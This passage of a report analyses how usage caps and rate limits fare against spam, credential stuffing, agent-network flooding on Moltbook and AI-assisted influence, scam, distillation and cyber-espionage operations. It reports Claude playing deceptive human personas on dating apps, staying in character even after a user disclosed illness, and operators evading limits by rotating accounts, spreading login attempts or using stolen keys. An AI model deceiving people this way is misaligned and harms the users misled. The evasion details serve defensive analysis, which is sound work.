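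For 5,000 messages, a ceiling of 0.3% allows 15 spam complaints. The water company can therefore send all its notices, or a million, as long as few recipients object. A spammer whose mail annoys one person in 100 breaks the rule at any volume above the threshold. This separates the two much better than a count of messages could. (Microsoft planned a flat cap on business email but abandoned it.)

Google enforced the rules gradually. According to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*, senders who broke them first received temporary errors on a small share of their mail, and rejections began in April 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that enforcement became stricter in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Google also uses rate caps as a penalty. Its 2024 list of error messages includes one for senders whose rate it had limited because their mail failed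 an authentication check.

According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, but the figures come from Google.

However, they mainly measure compliance. A spammer can authenticate mail from a domain they own, so a fall in unauthenticated mail need not mean an equal fall in spam. Authentication does make it harder for criminals to impersonate a bank, and it gives mail services a reliable name to attach complaints to.

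The volume threshold may also have contributed little to the fall. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication from every sender, and unauthenticated mail to Gmail users dropped by 75%. So a rule with no threshold had already produced a similar drop. The threshold mostly spares small senders from having to meet the full set of requirements.

The bulk-sender threshold also spares small attackers. Heiding and colleagues' phishing estimates use a limit of 100 emails per domain, and an attacker who keeps to it sends at most a fiftieth of the daily volume that would make the domain a bulk sender. Yahoo sets no fixed threshold. Mailgun reports that Marcel Becker of Yahoo told senders that any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender. This makes it harder to stay just short of bulk-sender status, but it also leaves honest senders less sure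 whether they qualify.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It opened in late January 2026 with no limit on how fast anyone could register accounts. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026). Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

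The average is a poor guide to a typical owner. If the total included the accounts from Nagli's test, they made up a third of it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found only about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by October, or 12% of the number registered. Uncapped registration made Moltbook look far larger than it was, but did not by itself fill it with posts.

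Nagli and his colleagues also found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Intruders could take the login token that proved an agent's identity and post in its name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that this made it unclear who was behind an account. A cap per account would have been unreliable for the same reason.

Moltbook went offline on 1 February and returned about 44 hours later. It had reset every login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents. The reset did not remove the registrations, and Fortune (2026) reported that the site still displayed more than 1.6 million agents two days after the restart.

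Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treats the shutdown as a natural experiment. Promotional posts made up 21% of the total on 31 January and 28% after the restart. Li infers that people with something to sell had the strongest reason to reconnect quickly. This is plausible, and it would suggest that a hurdle can increase the share of abuse if it discourages honest users more than abusers. But the share of promotional posts had already risen from 13% in the site's first two days, so it might have kept rising without a shutdown. Li also gives conflicting accounts of whether agents under close human direction or those on automatic schedules returned first.

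Requiring owners to reconnect did not prevent flooding. On 5 February, two days after the restart, four accounts posted about 118,000 comments. They often commented on the same post within seconds of each other, and Li concludes that one person probably controlled all four. Their share of all comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% in the following days. Li attributes the drop to intervention by the platform, but the only intervention Li describes is the shutdown, which happened before the flood. The operator may have just stopped posting. New heavy commenters, including one that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, partly replaced the four accounts.

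Moltbook already had a written rule against this flooding. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of the instructions that agents download from the site, and looked for changes in behaviour after each new rule. From 31 January, the instructions limited each agent to 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. The four flooding accounts averaged nearly 30,000 each in a day, so Moltbook's servers evidently did not enforce the limit. The archived files show when Moltbook announced a rule, but not whether its servers enforced it.

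| Date in 2026 | New rule | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 100 comments a day per agent | | No visible effect | New agents arrived in large numbers |
| 8 February | 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | 32.9 actions on the first day | 4.0 | Commenting collapsed across the site |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public | 12,176 posts a day, 8.3% flagged as spam | 31,629 posts a day, 15.6% flagged | Looser rules on following other agents |
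| About 1 March | An instruction not to post merely because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 | A redesign of the agents' whole routine |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, unlike gentle guidance. Their strongest example is the cap on new agents, where first-day activity fell 88%, but this example is weaker than it looks.

Almost all of the fall was in comments. New agents averaged 3.78 posts on their first day before the rule and 3.57 after it, so some agents still exceeded the limit of three. If the remaining actions were all comments, these fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, far below the 20 that the rule allowed. A cap of 20 could lower the average that far only if a few agents had been writing nearly all the comments. That is possible, since four accounts wrote a third of the comments on the site. But commenting was also falling across the whole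 site, from a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day to fewer than 10,000 a day by 11 or 12 February, so older agents, which the new rule did not cover, must have cut back as well.

The number of new agents also rose, from 24,478 in the week before the cap to 68,629 in the week after. Multiplying by the average number of first-day posts per agent gives a total of about 93,000 before the cap and 245,000 after it. The total grew more than two and a half times even though each new agent posted slightly less on average, because a per-account cap does not limit the number of accounts.

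The puzzle rule seems to have failed for the opposite reason, because posts and spam both rose after it. At the reported rates, posts flagged as spam increased from about 1,000 to 4,900 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a failure and suggest that the looser following rules made it worse. But two thirds of all posts were now waiting for verification. If those stayed hidden, visible posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, and the puzzle may have held back much of the increase. Judging the rule would require knowing how many of the visible posts were spam.

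Posts halved in March after a sentence of advice, not a cap, was added to the site's instructions for agents. Most agents on Moltbook download these instructions every 30 minutes and follow them step by step, so changing the wording can change how thousands of agents behave at once. But an operator who wants to flood the site can ignore any rule its servers don't enforce, as whoever ran the four accounts presumably did.

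The apparent effect of a different Moltbook rule depends on the measure used. In February, the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community. Such posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because posting of every kind had declined.

Overall activity kept falling for months. De Marzo and colleagues found that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later dropped by more than 90%, and that by October only a few tens of new agents became active each day. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Because the novelty wore off so quickly, almost any rule introduced after the first two weeks would appear to have reduced abuse.

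### Limits on books, grant applications and papers

Some organisations have adopted caps because AI makes it easy for people to submit more work than the organisations can read. Their problem is overload more than fraud, since people mostly submit under their own accounts or names, and a submission can waste a reviewer's time without deceiving anyone.

In September 2023, Amazon limited people who self-publish books through its Kindle service to three new titles a day. That is far more than a person could write, and it still allows each account 1,095 books a year. The cap might stop someone from uploading hundreds of generated books in an afternoon, but it would do little to stop someone who spreads the uploads over several months.

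In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set a much tighter limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher. It did so after some researchers submitted very large numbers, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. The unit the NIH counts is also much harder to fake than Amazon's. An application names a researcher and normally comes through a university or other institution, so few people could get a second allowance by inventing another researcher.

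STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November 2026, the conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the two previous meetings.

The cap may still have kept some papers out, since nobody knows how many people would have submitted without it. STOC also began publishing every submission with its authors' names and requiring a video in which an author explains the work, and either rule might have discouraged people from submitting. But a limit of five papers per author was unlikely to hold down the total, because 333 people could in principle have written all 1,665 papers without exceeding it. If most authors submit only one or two papers,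 the total depends mainly on how many people submit, and AI allows more people to do so.

Because the list is public, anyone could check whether the cap held authors back by counting the papers under each name. If many authors had exactly five and hardly any had four, many of those with five probably had more to submit. Platforms could publish similar counts for messages or posts without identifying anyone, and outsiders would learn more about who a limit affects than they would from a percentage fall in the total.

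## Login limits and credential stuffing: measurements of attack traffic

Caps on messages, posts and papers count what an account or author does, while a login limit counts attempts to get into an account, usually before the site knows who is making them. Credential stuffing is hard to limit this way because the attacker already has a password that worked on another site and needs only one attempt to find out whether it works on this one.

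A password stolen from one site often works on another because people reuse passwords. Verizon studied 14,742 devices infected with password-stealing software and found that, in the median case, only 49% of a user's saved passwords were distinct (Langlois, 2025, *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*).

### One attempt per account

Someone guessing one person's password needs many attempts, so a site can stop them by locking the account after repeated failures. A stuffing attack with 10,000 leaked pairs of usernames and passwords may try each account only once, so even a limit of two failures per account would never trigger. A stronger password doesn't help either if its owner also used it on a site that leaked it. *PassREfinder-FL* (2025), which proposes a way to predict stuffing risk between websites, therefore argues that stuffing needs completely different countermeasures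 from guessing.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US federal standards agency, set their main limit to counter guessing. They call for services to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account, and agencies may choose a lower number. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering locked accounts. One hundred different guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

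A strict lockout also lets an attacker shut out the real owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. To reduce that risk, NIST suggests a test for bots, waits between attempts that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, or checks for an unusual IP address, location, timing or browser. The bot test and the checks are more useful against credential stuffing than the lockout, because a site can apply them to the first attempt.

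| What the site counts | What it can detect | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per account | Many guesses at one person's password | Stuffing with one attempt per account |
| Attempts per network address | One address trying many accounts | Attacks from many addresses; honest users who share one |
| Accounts per device | One device trying many accounts | Attacks that appear to come from many devices; shared family devices |
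| Failures across the whole site | A large attack, however widely spread | Small, slow attacks; which attempts to refuse |

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, recommends that public services let several people register the same phone for logging in, but allows services to limit the number of accounts per device to prevent large-scale fraud.

### How many sites limit logins

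Al Roomi and Li (2023), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies*, created test accounts on popular websites and had software repeatedly try to log in with wrong passwords. About a quarter of the 18,000 sites they could assess limited the attempts, as did about a third of the 10,000 most popular sites. The true share may be higher, because the software could not finish the test on roughly half of the sites where it had an account, mainly because of bot tests. But the software tried only one account per site, so many of the limits it found may have been account lockouts, which credential stuffing would not trigger because it spreads attempts across many accounts.

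In a smaller study, Cai, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2024, *Towards Exploring Cross-Regional and Cross-Platform Differences in Login Throttling*) entered up to 25 wrong passwords by hand on ten large Chinese services and ten others, solving more than 300 bot tests. The website and the app of the same service often had different limits. If the two don't share a count, an attacker can make more attempts in total than either limit allows. The services outside China were more likely to accept the correct password after a long run of wrong ones.

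### Fast and slow attacks on two universities

Researchers can use test accounts to find out which limits exist, but not to learn what attackers do. *Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers' behavior using more than 34 million login requests to two American universities, covering seven months at one and three at the other.

They grouped the requests by network address and day, then kept those groups with more than a few attempts, most of which had failed. They also removed harmless cases, such as an email program that kept submitting an outdated password. This left 8,125 groups. Software clustered similar groups using 16 features, including timing, network and the share of leaked passwords. The researchers inspected the most suspicious clusters by hand and identified 29 as probable attacks.

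The attackers found working passwords for 1,157 accounts, though a second login step may have kept them out of some. Security staff at the first university had already discovered 37 of its 41 cases. At the second they had discovered six of 1,116. (They later confirmed 373 of the first 823 that the researchers reported, and lacked the records to check the rest.)

Four of the attacks on the second university show how much the attack pattern matters. The last column is a calculation of what a cap of 100 attempts per address per day would have let through if the attackers had not adapted.

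| Attack | Addresses | Attempts | Time active | Working passwords found | Attempts within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast flood | 12 | 169,573 | 11 hours | 0 | 1,200 |
| One address for a day | 1 | 5,103 | 23 hours | 777 | 100 |
| One attempt a minute | 1 | 13,289 | 15 days | 501 | 1,500 |
| Widely spread | 843 | 10,535 | 23 hours | 258 | 10,535 |

The fast flood was the easiest attack to notice. It was also the least harmful, because almost none of its usernames existed at the university. An attack at one attempt a minute would pass nearly any rate cap, but a volume cap of 100 attempts a day would have blocked 89% of it. That cap would not have affected the widely spread attack, which made only about 12 attempts per address.

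Islam and colleagues conclude that counting attempts per address or per username is ineffective against many attacks already in use. Daily caps look somewhat more promising in their data, since the attack that found 777 passwords came from one address. However, most attacks on this university used an older email login route with no rate limit, where attempts appeared to come from Microsoft's addresses rather than the senders' own. Capping those addresses might also have blocked ordinary email users.

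Both universities locked accounts for 15 to 30 minutes after too many failures. The researchers found no attack that sent attempts to one user fast enough to trigger a lockout. One campaign guessed about 25 passwords for each of 127 people without triggering one, and it would also have stayed within NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts.

Caps per address seem to work much better where attackers make little effort to avoid them. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) cites an experiment in which decoy servers banned an address after three failed attempts, and login attempts fell by 99.2%. But decoys probably attract a lot of indiscriminate attacks, and an attacker who wants accounts at a particular university has more reason to spread the attempts out.

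Stuffing also succeeds far more often per attempt than spam. The widely spread attack found a working password in one attempt out of 41, while the Storm botnet needed about 12 million emails for each attempted purchase. The attacker found about one working password for every three IP addresses used. A cap of three attempts per address would have required about 3,500 addresses instead of 843, which would deter the attacker only if addresses were expensive compared with what an account is worth.

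### Login traffic since 2024

Verizon's newer data come from companies that handle logins for other organisations. Langlois found that, over two years, credential stuffing made up 19% of login attempts on the median day. The figure was about 12% at small organisations and 25% at the largest, and the highest on any single day was 44%.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for about a fifth of the web, measures the share of login requests that contain leaked passwords. In *Password reuse is rampant*, Radwan and Zejnilovic found them in 52% of login requests to Cloudflare's free customers between September and November 2024. Bots made 95% of the attempts that used leaked passwords. Cloudflare put the share of requests with leaked credentials at 64% for the first week of March 2025. Its 2026 report gives 63% for a three-month period, according to PPC Land.

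These percentages measure stuffing only indirectly. The 2024 analysis checked the password alone, so it would flag someone who chose the same common password as a stranger. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that bots make 94% of all login attempts, while DIGIT describes the same figure as a share of fraudulent attempts only. Some bots are legitimate, such as an email program or an agent that logs in for its owner.

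Stolen credentials seem to have become a less common way into companies. They were the starting point of 22% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report and 13% in the next one, while attacks on software flaws rose to 31%, according to Security Point Break (2026). Part of the fall came from a change in how Verizon sorts cases. The category also includes passwords obtained by phishing, so its share is weak evidence of how common credential stuffing is.

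### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

Setting a fixed cap per address assumes that each address belongs to roughly one person or household. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or thousands of people may now share one address, because internet providers split scarce addresses among customers. If 1,000 people behind one address log in twice a day and mistype one password in ten, they produce 200 failures a day. A cap of 100 failures would block all of them by midday, while the attacker making 12 attempts per address would still get through.

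Counting failures across the whole site avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a site has 100,000 logins a day, close to the average in the university data, and 5% normally fail.

| Day | Login attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Busy | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary, plus the widely spread attack | 110,535 | 15,200 | 13.8% |
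| Ordinary, plus one attempt a minute | 100,900 | 5,800 | 5.8% |

A fixed threshold of 8,000 failures would raise a false alarm on the busy day, while a threshold of 10% would avoid this and still detect the widely spread attack. Neither would detect the slow attack. An alarm for the whole site doesn't identify the attacker's attempts, so refusing logins at that point would lock out everyone. Requiring an extra check from unfamiliar browsers would be more sensible.

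Thresholds can also adjust to the traffic. Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes a system that recommends a separate limit for each operation on a site, such as logging in or resetting a password. The system counts requests by session, identified by a token or cookie, so people who share an IP address have separate counts. It divides each session from the previous seven days into 10-minute periods and counts the requests in each. It reports the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of those counts, along with an overall recommended limit.

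If the 99th percentile for a login page is 12 requests per period, at least 99% of periods contained 12 or fewer. On a site with 200,000 periods a day, a limit of 12 could still interrupt up to 2,000. Cloudflare advises customers to use its overall recommendation, which accounts for variation between sessions, rather than any single percentile. It also suggests recording violations for a while before blocking anyone if confidence in a limit is low.

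Per-session limits can accommodate a surge of customers after a marketing campaign, because each customer still makes only a few requests. They are less effective against credential stuffing, because login attempts made in separate sessions each look like an ordinary visit. Cloudflare presents these limits as a defence against "blatant volumetric abuse" and refers customers to its bot detection products for the rest. Recalculating the limits from recent traffic is also risky, because an attack that lasts all week becomes part of what the system treats as normal.

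### What AI agents change

Credential stuffing was automated long before AI agents, and an agent would usually be a slow and expensive way to do it. The fastest phone agent in the Fudan experiments took 58 seconds per task. At that speed, one phone would need about a week to make the 10,535 attempts in the widely spread attack. Radwan and Zejnilovic describe bots that test thousands of combinations in seconds. DIGIT reports that attackers use ordinary browser-automation software to imitate human mouse movements and scrolling. A model provider's caps don't limit this software, because it doesn't call a model.

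Warnings about AI in credential attacks are often hypothetical. In its annual threat report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that an attacker "might" use a cheap AI subscription to collect credentials from thousands of targets. It also documents a case of AI use at a later stage, in which an intruder it calls GRUB1 gathered credentials with conventional scanning software, then used generative AI to find the most valuable data in unfamiliar company systems.

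Agents may therefore matter more after a login succeeds. An agent could cheaply search 258 accounts for the ones worth robbing, work that someone has to do. This would make each working password more valuable, so the attacker could afford more IP addresses and the same login cap would deter them less. Caps on the agent could slow the search, unless the attacker ran an open model.

### Making a leaked password worthless

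In the profit formula, a login cap limits *q*, the number of attempts, while other defences reduce *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

One way to limit credential stuffing is to stop people from using leaked passwords. NIST requires services to compare every new password with a list of common and compromised ones and reject any match. It sees little benefit in a very long list because the cap on failed logins already restricts guessing. That reasoning is weaker for stuffing, because the attacker may need only one attempt and the password may be too rare to appear on a short list.

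The university data suggest that these checks could prevent a good share of takeovers. At the second university, 46% of compromised users had last logged in with a leaked password before staff reported the problem, compared with 12% at the first. Warnings alone achieve less than forced resets. *AdaptAuth* (2025) cites a trial in which one in four warned users chose a stronger new password. *PassREfinder-FL* points out that no list can include passwords from a breach nobody has discovered.

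If an account requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, the right password is not enough to log in. If four fifths of the 258 accounts in the widely spread attack had required one on every login route, the attacker could have entered only about 52 with the password alone. A cap would have had to allow each address only two or three attempts a day to achieve the same reduction, which would be unworkable for shared addresses. However, the older email route at the second university did not support second factors, and Cloudflare describes malware that bypasses them by stealing the token of someone who has already logged in.

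Passkeys remove the reusable password. The user's device keeps a secret key for each site and uses it to answer a fresh challenge at every login, while the site stores only a matching public key. A thief who copies the site's database gets nothing that works on another site. The key is also tied to the site's name, so a fake login page cannot collect a usable answer. NIST classes this kind of login as resistant to phishing, unlike passwords and typed codes. But if an account with a passkey still accepts its old password, a leaked copy of that password will work, so the site must also limit password attempts.

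## Case reports of AI-assisted fraud, spam and influence campaigns

AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned for abuse. These often include the operators' own instructions, plans and progress reports, which login records lack. However, the cases are selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel rather than as typical. Each company also sees only what happens on its own models. Once the content moves to a social network, investigators depend on public posts and outside help, and much of what they know about a scam's income comes from the scammers' own messages.

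The selection of cases may also make caps look less effective than they are. If a limit stops a spammer on the first day, a threat team has little to investigate, so the reports mostly describe operations that existing limits failed to stop. The companies seldom state which limits applied to an account, so the best available test is to compare each operation's volume with caps that a model provider or platform could plausibly set.

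### Influence campaigns that needed little text

One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used Claude to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A custom program requested Bengali text in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions, probably for another AI model to draw. The operator turned the results into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. A separate script queued YouTube videos up to a month ahead. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience or that the party directed or funded the work.

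The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions:

1,500 headlines ÷ 15 per batch = 100 batches

100 batches ÷ 29 accounts ≈ 3.4 batches per account

Three or four batches per account would not trigger most volume caps. Even a cap of one batch per account per day would have let the 29 accounts produce everything in four days. At a generous estimate of 10,000 tokens per batch, the whole known output was a million tokens, which a single customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier is now allowed to generate in ten minutes. A cap of one batch per person per day would have spread the work over 100 days but still allowed three new fake stories every day.

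Anthropic states that the operator rotated accounts partly to get around limits, so at least one limit presumably hindered the work but did not stop it.

Other influence campaigns in the report used a single Claude account and spread their activity over many accounts elsewhere.

| Operation | Claude accounts | Known scale | Cap most likely to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | About 100 batches of text | A very low cap per person at the model provider |
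| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Batches of exactly 50 posts | None at the model provider; a cap per person on X |
| News sites run by a French advertising agency | 1 | 8,913 articles, about 70 sites and 320 X accounts | A daily cap on articles per customer |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 1 | About 300 fake influencer accounts | A cap on social media accounts per person |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 fake X accounts | A cap on social media accounts per person |

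The Kenyan operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and had Claude turn them into posts that read like spontaneous opinion. Most praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices or claimed that the opposition was falling apart. A limit on requests would count a batch of 50 posts as one request. The operator also used the same template to promote shops, so a counter would have recorded the same pattern for political and commercial work. Anthropic found that the political posts never reached a real audience.

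The French agency produced much more text, averaging about 49 articles a day if its 8,913 articles took six months. A cap of 20 articles per customer per day would have cut that output by more than half, but it would also have restricted any publisher or translation business with a similar workload. The same cap applied to each site would have had no effect, because each site published less than one article a day on average.

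Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One operator in the campaign reused the same file of instructions across hundreds of sessions. A horizon cap would have had little effect, because the next session could start from that file. Some of the most serious work was also small in volume, including files on 18 members of the European Parliament and testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council. No practical volume cap would have prevented the operator from writing that testimony.

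### Who posts matters more than how much

A batch of seven posts described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the best evidence on whether limiting output would limit reach. The posts came from a content operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. One user generated all seven with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

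OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the gap in views is so large that the conclusion seems reasonable. It suggests that a cap on the amount of text would do little to reduce the audience. An operator limited to one post would sensibly publish it from the account with 600,000 followers. Matching that post's views at 57 views per post would take about 2,600 posts, so a posting cap would mainly hinder operators who have no audience.

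Blocking the large account would have done far more, because an operator can replace an empty account by paying for another phone verification, but not one with 600,000 followers. But OpenAI could not establish how the text reached these accounts, and some of them also posted material its models had not written. Their owners may have been customers or sympathisers rather than the operator, so a cap on accounts per person might not have applied to them either.

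Posting comments in large volumes achieved very little without an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traces thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook to a marketing company in the Philippines. The company asked ChatGPT for bulk comments of up to ten words praising President Marcos or criticising the vice-president, and dozens of TikTok accounts posted them. The comments that investigators found had at most single-digit likes, shares or replies, and most had none. The company wanted to flood the comment sections of news reports, but on one Facebook post its several hundred comments were among about 23,000.

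The same number of comments can dominate a quieter page. In a separate operation, probably from China, ChatGPT accounts generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, most of them probably fake. A cap of one comment per person on each video could have prevented this, but the operators could have evaded a per-account cap by using more accounts. A limit on the amount of text generated would not have helped, because at 15 tokens each, the 220 comments total only 3,300 tokens.

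OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese, that generated short comments about data centres, tariffs and technology. One group often requested a specific number of comments at a time. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI found no evidence that they spread beyond the operation's own activity.

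Some campaigns reached larger audiences with modest output because established media published their work. One campaign defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina. Under its instructions, each fake account was to post 20 times a day, less than a hundredth of the 2,400 daily posts that Twitter once allowed. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites appear to have published some of its articles. In another case in OpenAI's February report, African news sites published articles under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. Investigators found the name on 53 articles, far too few for a volume cap to catch.

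In Anthropic's cases, the widest reach among real people also came through established outlets. One operator, working with Russian state media, used a single Claude account to help run a daily stream of material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A cap low enough to prevent a daily bulletin would also block most ordinary editorial work.

Repetition may be more effective against a platform's moderation system. The user of an account linked to Chinese law enforcement described filing thousands of complaints about one critic's posts on X, and claimed that X had restricted the critic's account as a result. OpenAI found evidence for some of the user's claims, but its report does not establish that the complaints caused the restriction. A platform could still reduce this risk by limiting the weight of repeated complaints about one person, regardless of which accounts send them.

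A cap set by the model provider would have missed most of that wider operation. When ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, the operators evidently went ahead without it. They reported running AI models on their own computers and using hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. By their own assessment, platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign. The posts that investigators found had few views, so those removals may have limited the campaign more than a cap on text could have.

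### Scams in which the victim writes first

A romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram. Workers there used ChatGPT and automated replies to build trust, then persuaded the victims to pay for a series of "tasks". Finally, they invented further fees to extract one last large payment.

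A cap on messages to strangers would not have applied to the first contact, because the victims responded to an advertisement. A limit on advertisements might have reduced the number of victims more directly, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged.

The scammers' messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either claim. If they had 300 targets, sent each one 50 messages a day and earned $3,000 a day, each message would bring in 20 cents. That is twice the yield assumed in the earlier profit example, so a cap on each account would have to be extremely low to deter them.

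A cap of 20 concurrent conversations across the whole operation would have affected it much more. But someone would have to recognise that the accounts belonged together, and the cap could also restrict customer-service companies, which may hold hundreds of conversations at once.

In the largest deception of this kind in Anthropic's report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps of its own and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the apps as fully human. The studio also used real workers, roughly one for every three personas, to handle video calls and other checks that Claude could not pass.

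Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, which sounds like an easy target for a cap. The averages are less conspicuous:

| Counted unit | Average number of AI messages |
|---|---|
| Whole operation | 117 a minute |
| Each AI persona | 36 a day |
| Each person on the apps | 7 a day |

A cap of 50 messages per persona per day would not have affected the average persona. Even if the studio had sent everything through one Claude account, its average of 117 requests a minute would have been about 3% of the 4,000 that Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows for Fable 5.2. Traffic was presumably higher at busy times, but reaching that limit would have taken more than thirty times the average.

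The studio had no reason to cap its own personas, but it made money from the deception partly by capping its customers' use. Matching and sending messages used up a quota, which customers had to buy coins to refill.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and individual exchanges did not show that users were paying to talk to someone they believed was real. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character, sometimes even after a user disclosed a serious illness. A much lower cap on the whole studio would have reduced the harm, but the same cap would have restricted honest companion apps with as many users.

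### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Illicit distillation depends on volume more than any other abuse in Anthropic's report. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers, and Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. A single answer is of little use to the copier, but millions can transfer a good deal of the original model's ability. Anthropic attributes several campaigns to Chinese AI companies and gives the number of accounts and exchanges for four of them.

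| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have cut Alibaba's peak by 88% and Zhipu's daily average by about 65%. It would not have affected an average Xiaomi or Moonshot account. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to restore its peak. That is a substantial obstacle, but when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

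The cap would also have stopped a lot of legitimate work. A coding agent that takes a turn every ten seconds makes 860 requests in under two and a half hours. A cap per company would be much harder to avoid and might not affect ordinary developers, if Anthropic could tell which accounts belonged to Alibaba.

Stolen access can also make the count misleading. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests counted against those customers' allowances. A low spending limit on each key would have protected its owner and slowed the hacker, who could still have switched to another stolen key.

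### From many actions to organised ones

Even a fast, highly automated attack can stay below a provider's rate cap. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in an operation against about 30 organisations, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. At the peak of the operation, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

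Five requests a second would be 300 a minute, well within the limits that Anthropic now publishes. The company first reported thousands of requests per second, which would have far exceeded an ordinary rate cap, but corrected the figure the next day. If a cap had limited how long the agent could run without human approval, the attackers could have given that approval themselves.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts from the year to March 2026 that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, to find what distinguishes the most dangerous users. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify and gave each a score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

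The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. But they also found that users asked for more help with activity inside networks they had already entered. Requests related to finding accounts there rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

The number of techniques a user employed correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, yet it received the maximum risk score. It differed from them in its orchestration software, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. Using an agent did not by itself distinguish the riskiest users, since 80% of all users in the study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

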